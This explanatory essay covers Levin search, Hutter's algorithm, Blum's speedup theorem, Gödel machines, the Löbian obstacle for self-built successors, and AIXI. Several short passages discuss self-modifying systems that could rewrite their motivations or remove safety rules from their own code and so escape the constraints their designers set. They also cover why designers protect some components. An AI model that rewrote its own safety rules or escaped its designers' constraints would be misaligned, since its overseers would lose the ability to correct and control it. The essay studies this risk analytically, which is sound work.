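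Levin search runs every possible program at the same time, checks each output, and stops at the first correct answer. A simplified version by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi shows how a computer can divide its time among infinitely many programs. It gives every second step to program 1, every second remaining step to program 2, and so on, which produces the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program 3 gets every eighth step, and program 30 gets about one step in a billion.

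Levin's own version gives a program of L bits a fraction 1/2ᴸ of the time, so each extra bit halves its share. With a suitable way of writing programs, the shares never add up to more than the total time. If some program of L bits takes t steps to find an answer and check it, Levin search finds an answer in at most 2ᴸ × t steps.

For a program of 100 bits, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. If that program found and checked its answer in a millionth of a second, Levin search could take 40 million billion years, nearly three million times the age of the universe. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and few useful programs are that short.

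But the factor is the same for every input. If the best program takes four times as long whenever the input doubles in length, the guaranteed limit on Levin search's running time also grows fourfold. For any problem of this kind, Levin search is asymptotically as fast as the best program, even if nobody has thought of that program yet.

The huge factor comes from trying programs in order of length, without knowing which are likely to be useful. Hutter reports that, with careful handling, researchers had successfully applied Levin search to some difficult machine-learning problems. A language model can also reduce the number of programs to try. FunSearch used two million programs for one problem, or about 2²¹. That is roughly the factor Levin search would need for a 21-bit program, which is less than three characters long.

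### The fastest algorithm for every well-defined problem

Levin search doesn't help when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Hutter's examples include matrix multiplication, where the known methods that are certain to catch every mistake take about as long as multiplying the matrices again. Hutter avoided this problem by searching for proofs.

Hutter's algorithm applies to what he calls well-defined problems. As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, these are problems whose solutions have formal proofs of correctness and time limits that are provable and quick to calculate. The user supplies a formal specification, or any correct algorithm, however slow. Three processes then run side by side:

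- One uses 10% of the computer's time to go through all possible proofs. Whenever a proof shows that some program solves the problem within a certain time limit, the process adds the program and its limit to a list.
- Another uses 10% to calculate what those limits are for the actual input, and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- The third uses 80% to run the program with the lowest limit found so far. It gives it one step, then starts again with two steps, four, eight and so on, switching whenever a better program turns up. It stops when a program finishes.

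Let p be any program on the list and t(x) its proven time limit on input x. Hutter proved that his algorithm's total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on the input. The 5 comes from the repeated restarts. The first run that is long enough can be up to twice as long as necessary, and all the earlier runs together take about as long again, which makes four times the limit. Because these runs get only 80% of the computer's time, the four becomes five. Schmidhuber (2006), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, describes a version in which the factor is barely above 1.

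If we give Hutter's algorithm the school method for multiplying matrices, its proof search will eventually find a proof that Strassen's method is correct and fast. For large enough matrices, Hutter's algorithm will take at most about five times the proven time limit for Strassen's method. It will also find any better method that has such a proof. If OpenAI's October 2026 proof is right, Hutter's algorithm has been able to match the exponent in that proof since 2002, although nobody knew that such a low exponent was possible.

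This is useless in practice because c, the time it takes to find the proof, is too large. Hutter estimates c as 40 × 2^(L+1) times a number that grows with the square of L, where L is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 1,000 bits is about 125 characters long, much shorter than a real proof that a program is correct, but c would still be more than 10³⁰² steps. The other constant, d, is 40 × 2ᴹ, where M is the combined length of the program and its time limit. If M is 100, d is about 5 × 10³¹, and the algorithm may need that many steps for each step of calculating the time limit.

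A user who wants many answers has to spend the time c only once, because the proof search doesn't depend on the input and can continue where it stopped. Hutter hoped that better theorem provers might reduce the constants. He also warned that ignoring constants when comparing algorithms can be seriously misleading, and his own algorithm is perhaps the most extreme example.

A problem's asymptotically fastest solutions do not have to be long and complicated. If we give Hutter's algorithm the shortest program that provably solves the problem, the combination is only slightly longer than that program and still has the speed guarantee. Hutter's algorithm would also never put itself on its list, because its own proof system can't prove that it is correct, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. Such a proof would show that the system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent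 system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

For poorly specified problems, Hutter says, his theorem "does not help at all", which rules out programs like Barstow's.

### Functions with no fastest program

Levin's and Hutter's algorithms both find something close to the best program. But in 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some computable functions have no best program. In *Ten Years of Speedup*, van Emde Boas (1975) concluded that a perfect program optimiser was no more realistic than a machine that proves the consistency of mathematics.

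By Blum's speed-up theorem, for any computable function r, however fast it grows, there is a computable function f that outputs only 0 or 1 and has no fastest program. If one program for f takes T(n) steps on input n, a much faster one takes S(n) steps, where r(S(n)) ≤ T(n) for all but finitely many inputs.

If r(s) is 2ˢ, then on a large enough input where the old program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the new one takes at most 1,000. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on without end, though each improvement may begin only at larger inputs. The theorem applies to memory as well as time. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, explains that it applies to any measure that has a value exactly when the program stops, provided a computer can check whether that value equals a given number.

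In 1971, Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, gave a simpler proof, which measures memory. With r(s) = 2ˢ, it uses the memory limits h(1) = 1, h(2) = 3, h(3) = 9, h(4) = 513 and so on, where each limit is 2 to the power of the one before, plus 1. Now number all possible programs and go through the inputs in order:

1. For input n, look for the lowest-numbered program i that you haven't crossed out and that gives an answer using less memory than h(n − i).
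2. If there is one, make f(n) different from its answer and cross the program out.
3. If there isn't one, make f(n) zero.

You can never cross out a program that computes f, because that would mean its answer was wrong. So if program number i computes f, it needs at least h(n − i) units of memory on all large inputs.

A program can still save memory by storing a table of f's early values. Only some of the first k programs are ever crossed out, and none are after a certain input. If the table covers every input up to that point, the program can ignore the first k programs on later inputs and use only h(n − k) units of memory. Setting k to i + 1 gives a program that beats program i by the required amount, and a larger k gives an even better one.

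However, no general method can work out how long the table has to be, because the length depends on which programs you will eventually cross out. Van Emde Boas explains that the faster program is one of a finite set of about equally efficient candidates, but the others give wrong answers for a few inputs. In 1971 Blum proved that for large enough speed-ups, no algorithm can turn every program for such a function into a faster one.

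Hutter's algorithm avoids contradicting Blum's theorem by ignoring programs without proofs. If a computer could list enough programs for f to include a much faster alternative to every program, it could run all the listed programs side by side and be nearly as fast as any of them, which would contradict the endless speed-up. A computer can list every program that has a proof of correctness, so those programs can't include all the faster alternatives.

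Hartmanis and Hopcroft give the odd consequence that, for some functions, a computer that performs an enormous number of operations a second has no advantage over one that performs one operation every hundred years. Whatever program the fast computer runs, another program finishes sooner on the slow computer for all large enough inputs.

### How artificial are these functions?

Blum's functions have no use outside the theorem, and Monroe (2009), in *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*, calls them unnatural for that reason. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, says that most experts think no natural problem behaves this way. Hartmanis and Hopcroft proved that many functions have a program that no other can beat by more than a certain factor. The theorem also guarantees a speedup only on "all but finitely many inputs", and van Emde Boas notes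 that a program that becomes faster only for inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless in practice.

Weaker versions of endless improvement may occur in ordinary problems. Monroe reports that some researchers suspect that matrix multiplication and whole-number multiplication have a slight speed-up, partly because people have found so many algorithms for them. Coppersmith and Winograd proved in 1982 that for every matrix multiplication scheme of Strassen's kind, another has a lower exponent. Similarly, the algorithm that Pass derived from OpenAI's proof has an exponent that approaches 9/4 without reaching it.

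However, this doesn't mean that matrix multiplication lacks a best algorithm in Blum's sense. One algorithm could switch to better schemes as the matrices grow, as Hutter's does. Any program that eventually beats Hutter's by more than a constant factor must lack a proof of correctness or an easily calculated time limit. So if matrix multiplication has an endless speed-up, people could not keep finding algorithms with proofs and simple time limits that left Hutter's further and further behind.

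Monroe's main candidate for a large natural speed-up is recognising tautologies, formulas of logic that are true whatever their parts stand for, such as "p or not p". He suspects that every program for this task is very slow on some infinite family of inputs. If so, a programmer could always add a line that accepts that family immediately, but the new program would have a slow family of its own. Unlike Blum's speed-up, this one would not apply to almost all inputs, though it would apply to infinitely many. Nobody has proved that this speed-up exists, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

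### Beating an algorithm without finding the best one

None of these theorems prevents a machine from beating a particular human algorithm. AlphaEvolve's matrix scheme with 48 products beats Strassen's 49 whether or not 47 is possible. People can also sometimes prove that an algorithm is the best, and Zwirn notes that it is enough to prove a lower bound and find an algorithm whose running time grows no faster. But the theorems rule out a single method that could do this for every problem.

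The limits don't give people an advantage either. Schmidhuber thinks some researchers were mistaken to conclude from Gödel's work that machines would always be inferior because people can see that certain unprovable statements are true. People who "see" the truth of such a statement are assuming that the axioms are consistent, and a program can make the same assumption. Chaitin's limit applies to a mathematician who works from a fixed set of axioms as well as to a computer.

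Hutter's theorem guarantees that a mechanical search will eventually find a program that is faster than a human algorithm if there is a proof of the program's correctness and speed. But Levin's and Hutter's searches never improve the way they search, unlike the Gödel machine Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003). Hutter ended his paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. Levin search, matrix multiplication and his own algorithm all suggested that it does, but he said this might only reflect "our inability to do better".

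## Can a program prove that rewriting itself is an improvement?

Unlike Levin's and Hutter's methods, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite all its software, including its search program, once it has proved that the change will be an improvement.

### How a Gödel machine works

The machine has a single life, during which its environment gives it rewards. Its software starts with two parts that run side by side. A solver deals with the environment and can be any existing method, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for a reason to change the software. In Schmidhuber's design, the process goes like this:

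1. The designer chooses a utility function, u, for the machine to maximise. It is usually the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.
2. The designer writes axioms. They describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what each action costs, what people know about the environment, and the machine's own initial software. They also include the definition of u and the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability.
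3. The proof searcher runs many short programs that write proofs. These can extend a proof only with an axiom, a valid inference or an observed fact about the machine's memory, so no proof ever contains an invalid step.
4. Such a program can also write a "switch program", which would rewrite the machine's software.
5. The searcher tries to prove a target theorem about some moment t₁ in the near future: u(run the switch program at t₁) > u(carry on as before at t₁).
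6. If it finds a proof before t₁, the machine waits until t₁ and runs the switch program. This can replace the solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even u, as long as the new u is better by the standards of the old one.

A program can contain a full description of itself without an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions, because it can use one piece of text twice. The instruction `Print the following, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the following, then print it again in quotation marks:"` works this way. Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks.

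The proof searcher is a form of Levin search that tries proof-writing programs instead of candidate answers. It starts out as slow as ordinary Levin search, but u depends on its running time, so the machine can increase u by replacing the searcher with a faster one.

Some rewrites are easy to justify. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the solver begins with a long calculation that brings no reward, while the environment gives a reward for every press of a lever. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the calculation and start pressing the lever. It might also delete its proof searcher, because searching for proofs brings no reward either.

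### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making the rewrite now has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find another one. This is because the option of carrying on as before includes every rewrite the searcher might find later, so the target theorem is false if waiting would be better.

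For example, suppose a machine has a million steps left and earns a point every 10 steps. If it carries on, its searcher will find a rewrite after 400,000 steps that lets it earn a point every 2 steps, so carrying on is worth 40,000 + 300,000 = 340,000 points. The machine is considering two switch programs, each of which takes 1,000 steps to run and installs a solver that earns a point every 8 steps.

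- One deletes the proof searcher. It is worth 999,000 ÷ 8 = 124,875 points, so the target theorem is false, even though the new solver is better than the old one.
- The other keeps the proof searcher, which finds the excellent rewrite 1,000 steps late. It is worth 50,000 + 299,500 = 349,500 points, so the target theorem is true.

Comparing only the solvers would show no difference between them. The machine doesn't have to calculate these totals, but it must prove which is larger.

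A "globally optimal" rewrite is optimal relative to the utility function, the axioms and the machine's initial proof searcher, and is not necessarily the best possible software. A machine with a poor searcher gains little by waiting for a better rewrite, so a mediocre one can count as globally optimal.

Axioms can also be consistent without being true. Axioms describing a processor that never makes mistakes can be consistent, but a rewrite that they validly prove to be an improvement might fail on a real processor. Schmidhuber suggests using axioms about probabilities instead, since all physical hardware makes errors.

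### The limits Schmidhuber admits

Schmidhuber lists several limitations:

- Some useful rewrites have no proof from the machine's axioms. The machine has to ignore them even if it has unlimited time.
- Other rewrites have proofs, but a real machine has too little time or memory to find them.
- Some artificial environments and utility functions make it impossible to prove any target theorem. He compares this with Blum's speed-up theorem.
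- The machine can't observe all its own memory directly, because reading some parts changes them.

Schmidhuber argues that Rice's theorem does not restrict a program to proving trivial improvements, because the theorem is about programs with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events.

Schmidhuber also thinks these limits shouldn't worry us, because people face them too. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) claims that if no rewrite is provably useful, "humans will not find one either". This is too strong, because engineers often adopt a new way of training neural networks after it does well in tests, without any proof that it will work on the next model. A designer could add axioms that connect test results with future performance, and the machine could then use test results in its proofs, but those proofs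 would guarantee an improvement only if the axioms were true.

### Why nobody has built one

No full working version of the Gödel machine is known. Its initial search is far too slow to find any but the shortest proof-writing programs, and it has to find at least one useful proof before it can speed itself up. Proofs about real software are very long. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof of about 200,000 lines for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. That proof shows only that the code meets its specification. A Gödel machine would also have to prove that its new code will earn more reward in an uncertain world, and nobody has a complete set of axioms for environments such as an office or a stock market.

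Later systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on test scores instead of proofs. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, call their system an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine, but its estimates also come from test scores and don't guarantee that a rewrite is an improvement.

Schmidhuber also contributed to a design that gives up optimality. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues assume that a machine will always have too little knowledge, time and memory, and that nobody can fully describe its environment in advance. They expect only that the machine will do its best.

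The AERA architecture starts with a small amount of hand-written code, called a seed. As it runs, it builds models of its environment and of itself, and drops those that predict or perform badly. It learns, plans and directs its attention simultaneously. When time or memory runs short, it postpones its less important goals.

AERA can therefore correct a false belief about its environment, whereas a Gödel machine could rely on a false axiom for as long as it runs. But AERA can also make harmful changes, and Nivel and colleagues exclude tasks that require strictly predictable behaviour. A Gödel machine has no protected part, but they stop AERA from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, because it might otherwise escape the constraints its designers imposed.

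An AERA prototype learned to hold live conversations with people by observing them. This shows that a system can learn a complicated skill from a small seed. To show recursive self-improvement, the prototype would also have to become better at learning.

### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine has another difficulty, which would remain even on an infinitely fast computer. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "P has a proof in S". Löb's theorem is:

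If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

In words, if a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P. This is surprising, because □P → P looks like something that any sensible system should accept for every P, including the false ones. The argument, all of which S can carry out, goes like this:

1. Use self-reference to write a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then P is true".
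2. Suppose L has a proof. S can check proofs, so it can also prove that L has one.
3. L and "L has a proof" together imply P. So if L has a proof, P has one too.
4. We assumed that S proves □P → P. So if L has a proof, P is true.
5. Step 4 is exactly what L means, so we have just proved L.
6. L therefore has a proof, and by step 4, P is true.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that S never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that S is consistent. So if S proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. This is the Gödel result that keeps Hutter's algorithm off its own list.

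### Successors that lose strength

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to programs that build their own successors. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in the formal system S that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because the successor is meant to find actions that the original agent didn't. So it needs a proof that for every action a, if S proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

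By Löb's theorem, a formal system S can prove "if S proves this action is safe, then it is safe" only if S can already prove that the action is safe. To prove this for all actions, S would have to prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle, where to "trust" a successor means to prove formally that its conclusions will be true.

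The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let S0 be some basic axioms. S1 adds an axiom that any action S0 proves safe really is safe, S2 adds the same axiom about S1, and S3 adds it about S2.

| Agent | Acts on proofs in | Strongest system on this list it can approve for a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | S3 | S2 |
| Ben | S2 | S1 |
| Cleo | S1 | S0 |
| Dan | S0 | none |

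Ada can build Ben, Ben can build Cleo, and Cleo can build Dan. Dan may be a million times faster than Ada, and S0 may be enough for him to check a sorting program, but he can't approve a successor that reasons as well as he does. Starting from S1000 would allow a thousand generations instead of three, but the chain would still end.

Schmidhuber argues that any proof of a target theorem also covers the later rewrites that the new software will make. He is right about that, but Löb's theorem limits which of these proofs exist. To show in general that a new proof searcher will choose good rewrites, the machine would have to prove that whatever follows from its axioms is true. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and the machine can't prove even this weaker claim.

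Rewrites that improve only the solver can avoid the problem because they can leave later rewrites unchanged. Speeding up the proof searcher is harder to justify than it looks, because finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are good.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is never to replace the proof checker. The machine can rewrite everything else, but the original checker must approve each important action, so nobody has to prove in advance that a new checker is trustworthy. But the machine can then never adopt stronger axioms, and the checker may become a bottleneck.

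Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a method in which every generation uses the same axioms. These refer to an unspecified whole number κ (kappa), and each agent trusts its successor's proofs with κ reduced by one. The chain of successors therefore has no stated length, but the method guarantees safety for only κ more steps.

Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that a system can know the probabilities it gives to statements, including statements about those same probabilities, as accurately as we like but never exactly. This avoids the paradoxes, but no program can calculate such a set of probabilities. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* argues that any error in an agent's knowledge of its future choices carries over in full to the final guarantee. The agent has to learn to make that error vanish,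 and it may not succeed.

Designers can also limit how far ahead the guarantee applies. For example, an agent can simulate a successor for a million steps and check the result, but this guarantees nothing about later steps.

### Can a language model be a Gödel machine?

In the 1940s, John von Neumann studied machines that build other machines. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler ones, but that machines above it could build others at least as complex as themselves. His self-reproducing machine did this by carrying a complete description of itself.

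Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that self-improvement has a similar threshold, in that a program must be able to read a full description of itself and simulate its own behavior. Their theoretical program simulates its own code for a fixed number of steps, passes the result to an evaluator, and then has a modifier write the next version. Such a program exists by a theorem of Stephen Kleene: for any computable function f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e).

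The July preprint's boldest claim is that this program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and inherits its optimality theorem. To show this, Zhang and colleagues replace the evaluator with a checker that accepts only proofs of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and the modifier with a proof searcher like his. Someone must also supply the utility function and a consistent set of axioms. The two designs then accept rewrites under the same conditions by definition. The equivalence shows that a Gödel machine fits their framework, but the optimality guarantee doesn't extend to a language model that judges its changes by test scores.

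The preprint describes no version that both avoids the Löbian obstacle and keeps Schmidhuber's guarantee of global optimality. One version avoids the obstacle by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps, and the preprint acknowledges that this gives up global optimality. The version with proofs keeps the guarantee, but Löb's theorem then limits which rewrites it can approve.

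They do not claim that any current model qualifies. They find only partial self-knowledge in language models and suggest three reasons: the models lack full access to their own weights, can do only limited computation in a single pass, and may describe themselves by repeating phrases from their training data. Fan and colleagues' tools for reading and editing weights provide some of that missing access, but their model chose its edits by testing them.

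Their framework also implies that a program able to rewrite all its code can, by some series of edits, remove any safety rule in that code. A particular program might never do this, but the possibility supports Nivel and colleagues' decision to prevent their program from editing some of its parts, as Lenat had to do with EURISKO.

### Are human designers any freer?

Some philosophers have argued that Gödel's theorem limits machines but not people. John Lucas made the best-known case in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). For any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a sentence that the machine can't prove, which roughly means "this machine cannot prove this sentence". Lucas argued that we can see the sentence is true, so no machine can be a complete model of a human mind. If he was right, a person might recognise a good rewrite that a Gödel machine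 could never adopt.

Schmidhuber replies that people who "see" this are only assuming the machine is consistent, an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960. Nobody would know whether that assumption was true of a program complicated enough to imitate a mathematician, and mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves.

Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person could be a machine without knowing which one, and so be unable to write down the sentence. People also have similar blind spots. C. H. Whiteley's example was, in effect, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this doesn't make them cleverer than him.

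The physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar view in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a mathematician knows that her reasoning is sound and equivalent to some program F. She can then conclude that F is sound, and so that F's Gödel sentence is true. But F can't prove that sentence, so her reasoning isn't equivalent to F. Penrose concluded that her reasoning can't be equivalent to any program she could know.

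David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that she knows her own reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine, for much the same reason that Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving that everything it proves is true.

Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems of arithmetic that people can never solve. He leaned towards the former but did not claim to have proved it. Schmidhuber says "we do not know" whether people are Gödel machines that reason with probabilities.

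The replies to Lucas and Penrose seem stronger to me than the original argument, which would matter little to algorithm design even if it were sound. When people approve a successor, they rarely ask for the kind of proof that Löb's theorem rules out. A professor who can't prove that a student's future theorems will all be true can still read the thesis and examine the student, and a program can judge its successor on similar evidence.

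## What does the theory of universal intelligence say about designed learners?

Tests can show which of two learners is better, but they can't show how much better a learner could be. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that, given enough data, does almost as well as any program could. Marcus Hutter later extended it into an ideal agent, which both predicts and acts. No computer can run either exactly, but theorists can use them to ask how capable a designed learner could be and how complicated it would have to be.

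### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's predictor sees a string of bits, x, and gives a probability for the next bit. It uses every program that could have printed x, and gives shorter programs more weight:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum (Σ) covers every program p whose output begins with x when run on U, a fixed universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. The length of p in bits is |p|. The chance that |p| coin tosses spell out p is 2^(−|p|), so M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x if we feed it random bits. The next bit is 1 with probability M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 on the end.

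Suppose that x is 010101 and that only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the predictor gives a probability of 32/33, or 97%, that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 1, the predictor discards the shorter program.

The predictor is equivalent to a weighted average of prediction rules, which limits how much worse it can do than any one of them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a predictor log₂(1/q) penalty points when it assigned a probability of q to the bit that appeared, so a 50% prediction adds 1 point and a 25% prediction adds 2. If a rule has a weight of w, the average gives every string at least w times the probability that the rule gives it. The average's total penalty can therefore exceed the rule's by at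 most log₂(1/w) points, whatever the sequence. For a rule with a weight of 1/1,024, that is 10 points, even after a billion bits.

A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer. But a prediction is the ratio of two such numbers, so estimates of it can go up or down, and in general there is no way to tell when they are close to the true value.

### From prediction to action

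At each step t, Hutter's agent, AIXI, takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. An environment, ν (nu), gives the probability of each series of percepts for any series of actions. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages over all those whose probabilities a computer can approach from below:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

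K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for it. If AIXI has a lifetime of m steps, it chooses the action aₜ that maximises

Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [(rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)].

Each Σ adds up the possible percepts at one step, and each max assumes that AIXI will then take the best action available.

This planning accounts for what the agent might learn from an action. Suppose a left button always gives a reward of 0.5, while a right button has a 20% chance of being one that always gives 1 and an 80% chance of being one that always gives 0. With ten steps to go, pressing left every time yields 5. Trying the right button once and then choosing the better one yields 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6 on average, so AIXI would try it. With only two steps to go, trying the right button first yields 0.8 on average, compared with 1 for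 pressing left twice, so AIXI would keep pressing left.

In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned the same average into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

π is a policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action after any history, and V(π, ν) is the total reward it can expect in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Υ (upsilon) is therefore a policy's average success across all environments, with simple ones counting most. AIXI gets the highest possible score if both use the same universal machine, but only because AIXI maximises this very sum by definition.

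Ordinary programs can come as close to that score as we like. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this with a policy that looks up AIXI's first k actions in a table and then acts arbitrarily. The policy loses almost nothing if rewards after step k count for little. But with two possible percepts at each step, a table for 100 steps needs more than 10³⁰ entries, and no single program can compute the right entries for every k.

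### How uncomputable is AIXI?

If AIXI were computable, there would also be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step after it does anything else. This environment has some weight w in AIXI's average. AIXI would learn to predict its own rewards of 0 there, so its expected reward would fall below w. But switching to another action would have an expected reward of at least w, so AIXI would not be choosing the best action, which contradicts its definition.

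Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, also measured how far AIXI is from being computable. A level-1 oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will stop. A level-2 oracle does the same for programs that can consult a level-1 oracle, and so on. The table gives an oracle level sufficient to run each version of AIXI.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed margin of optimal |
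|---|---|---|
| Limited lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| Unlimited lifetime, Hutter's definition | 3 | 2 |
| Unlimited lifetime, revised definition | 2 | 1 |

Exact optimality is harder because the agent has to detect exact ties between actions. Hutter's definition adds a level of difficulty because it counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Under that definition, an agent choosing between a reward of 1 just before the world ends and a reward of 0.01 in a world that continues without further rewards takes the 0.01. The revised definition counts every reward.

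Level 1 matters because an ordinary computer can approach anything on that level through a series of guesses that eventually settle. Leike and Hutter thought an ideal agent beyond this level would be useless as a guide to research, so they considered their revised, nearly optimal AIXI a success. Sterkenburg doubts that such guesses are much use for prediction, because a user has to stop at some point and act on the latest one. If a program decides when to stop, the guesses and the stopping rule together form an ordinary computable predictor, which loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive.

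Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per action. It first searches for programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. Before each action, it runs all of them and follows the one that predicts the highest reward. This takes about t × 2ˡ steps per action, on top of the initial search. If l is 100 and t is a million, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 40 billion years for each action.

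Practical approximations save time by considering far fewer environments. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built one that learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man. It replaced the set of all programs with a restricted family of models that people had chosen.

### Which universal machine?

All these formulas depend on the choice of machine U, because a program that is short on one machine can be long on another. For Solomonoff's predictor this matters little in the long run, since changing the machine changes the number of mistakes on a computable sequence by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

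The main example is a "dogmatic" machine, which gives a lot of weight to an environment called hell. Hell can be built around any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. As long as the agent follows the policy, hell behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever. An agent that follows the policy never sees any evidence against hell, so hell's probability never falls. If that probability is 10/11, the agent expects at most 1/11 of the maximum reward from deviating. An agent that expects 20% of the maximum from the left button will therefore never try the right one, even if the right one would give five times as much reward.

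For some choices of universal Turing machine, AIXI can score close to the lowest possible intelligence on a scale defined by a different machine. A policy that does nothing can score close to the highest on a scale made for it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory".

One reply is that such machines are contrived and that a natural one would behave well. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for a natural machine by studying how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the average he needed does not exist. Another reply is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard computer, and be simulated by it, using short translation programs. This leaves open which computer is the standard, and it may not exclude much. A dogmatic machine that gives AIXI's usual mixture a weight of only about one in a thousand needs just 10 extra bits to simulate the standard computer,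 and the standard computer can simulate the dogmatic machine with a short program whenever the dogma is simple.

Leike and Hutter's more practical reply is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. An agent called BayesExp eventually does as well as possible on average, whatever the machine, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents a version that stays within level 1. But BayesExp has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the guarantee by falling into a trap, where no agent can do well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the dogmatic prior as an example of how AIXI can still fail.

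Schmidhuber calls the ideal a yardstick for practical AI, but real learners are hard to measure against it. As Sterkenburg points out, any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's for some choice of machine and time limit. His example is a 2025 study in which neural networks with random weights tended to compute functions that a common compression program can shorten. He finds this interesting as evidence of the assumptions built into such networks, but not as evidence that they are approaching a universal ideal.

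### Powerful predictors are complicated

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that no computable predictor is almost as simple and general as Solomonoff's, which has a one-line definition. His predictors guess 0 or 1 at each step, with unlimited time and data, and count as having learned a sequence if they eventually stop making mistakes.

His first result is that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Each bit of that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the earlier bits. For example, a predictor that guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last bit is wrong at every step of 101010… Predicting probabilities instead doesn't help, because each bit can be the one given the lower probability. Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal logic of induction.

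The sequence that defeats a predictor is also about as simple as the predictor, since a program for it needs only the predictor's code and an instruction to reverse each guess. Legg's main theorem follows from this:

1. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits.
2. Some sequence defeats it, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than n.
3. The sequence is at most a few bits more complex than the predictor.
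4. The predictor's own complexity is therefore at least about n.

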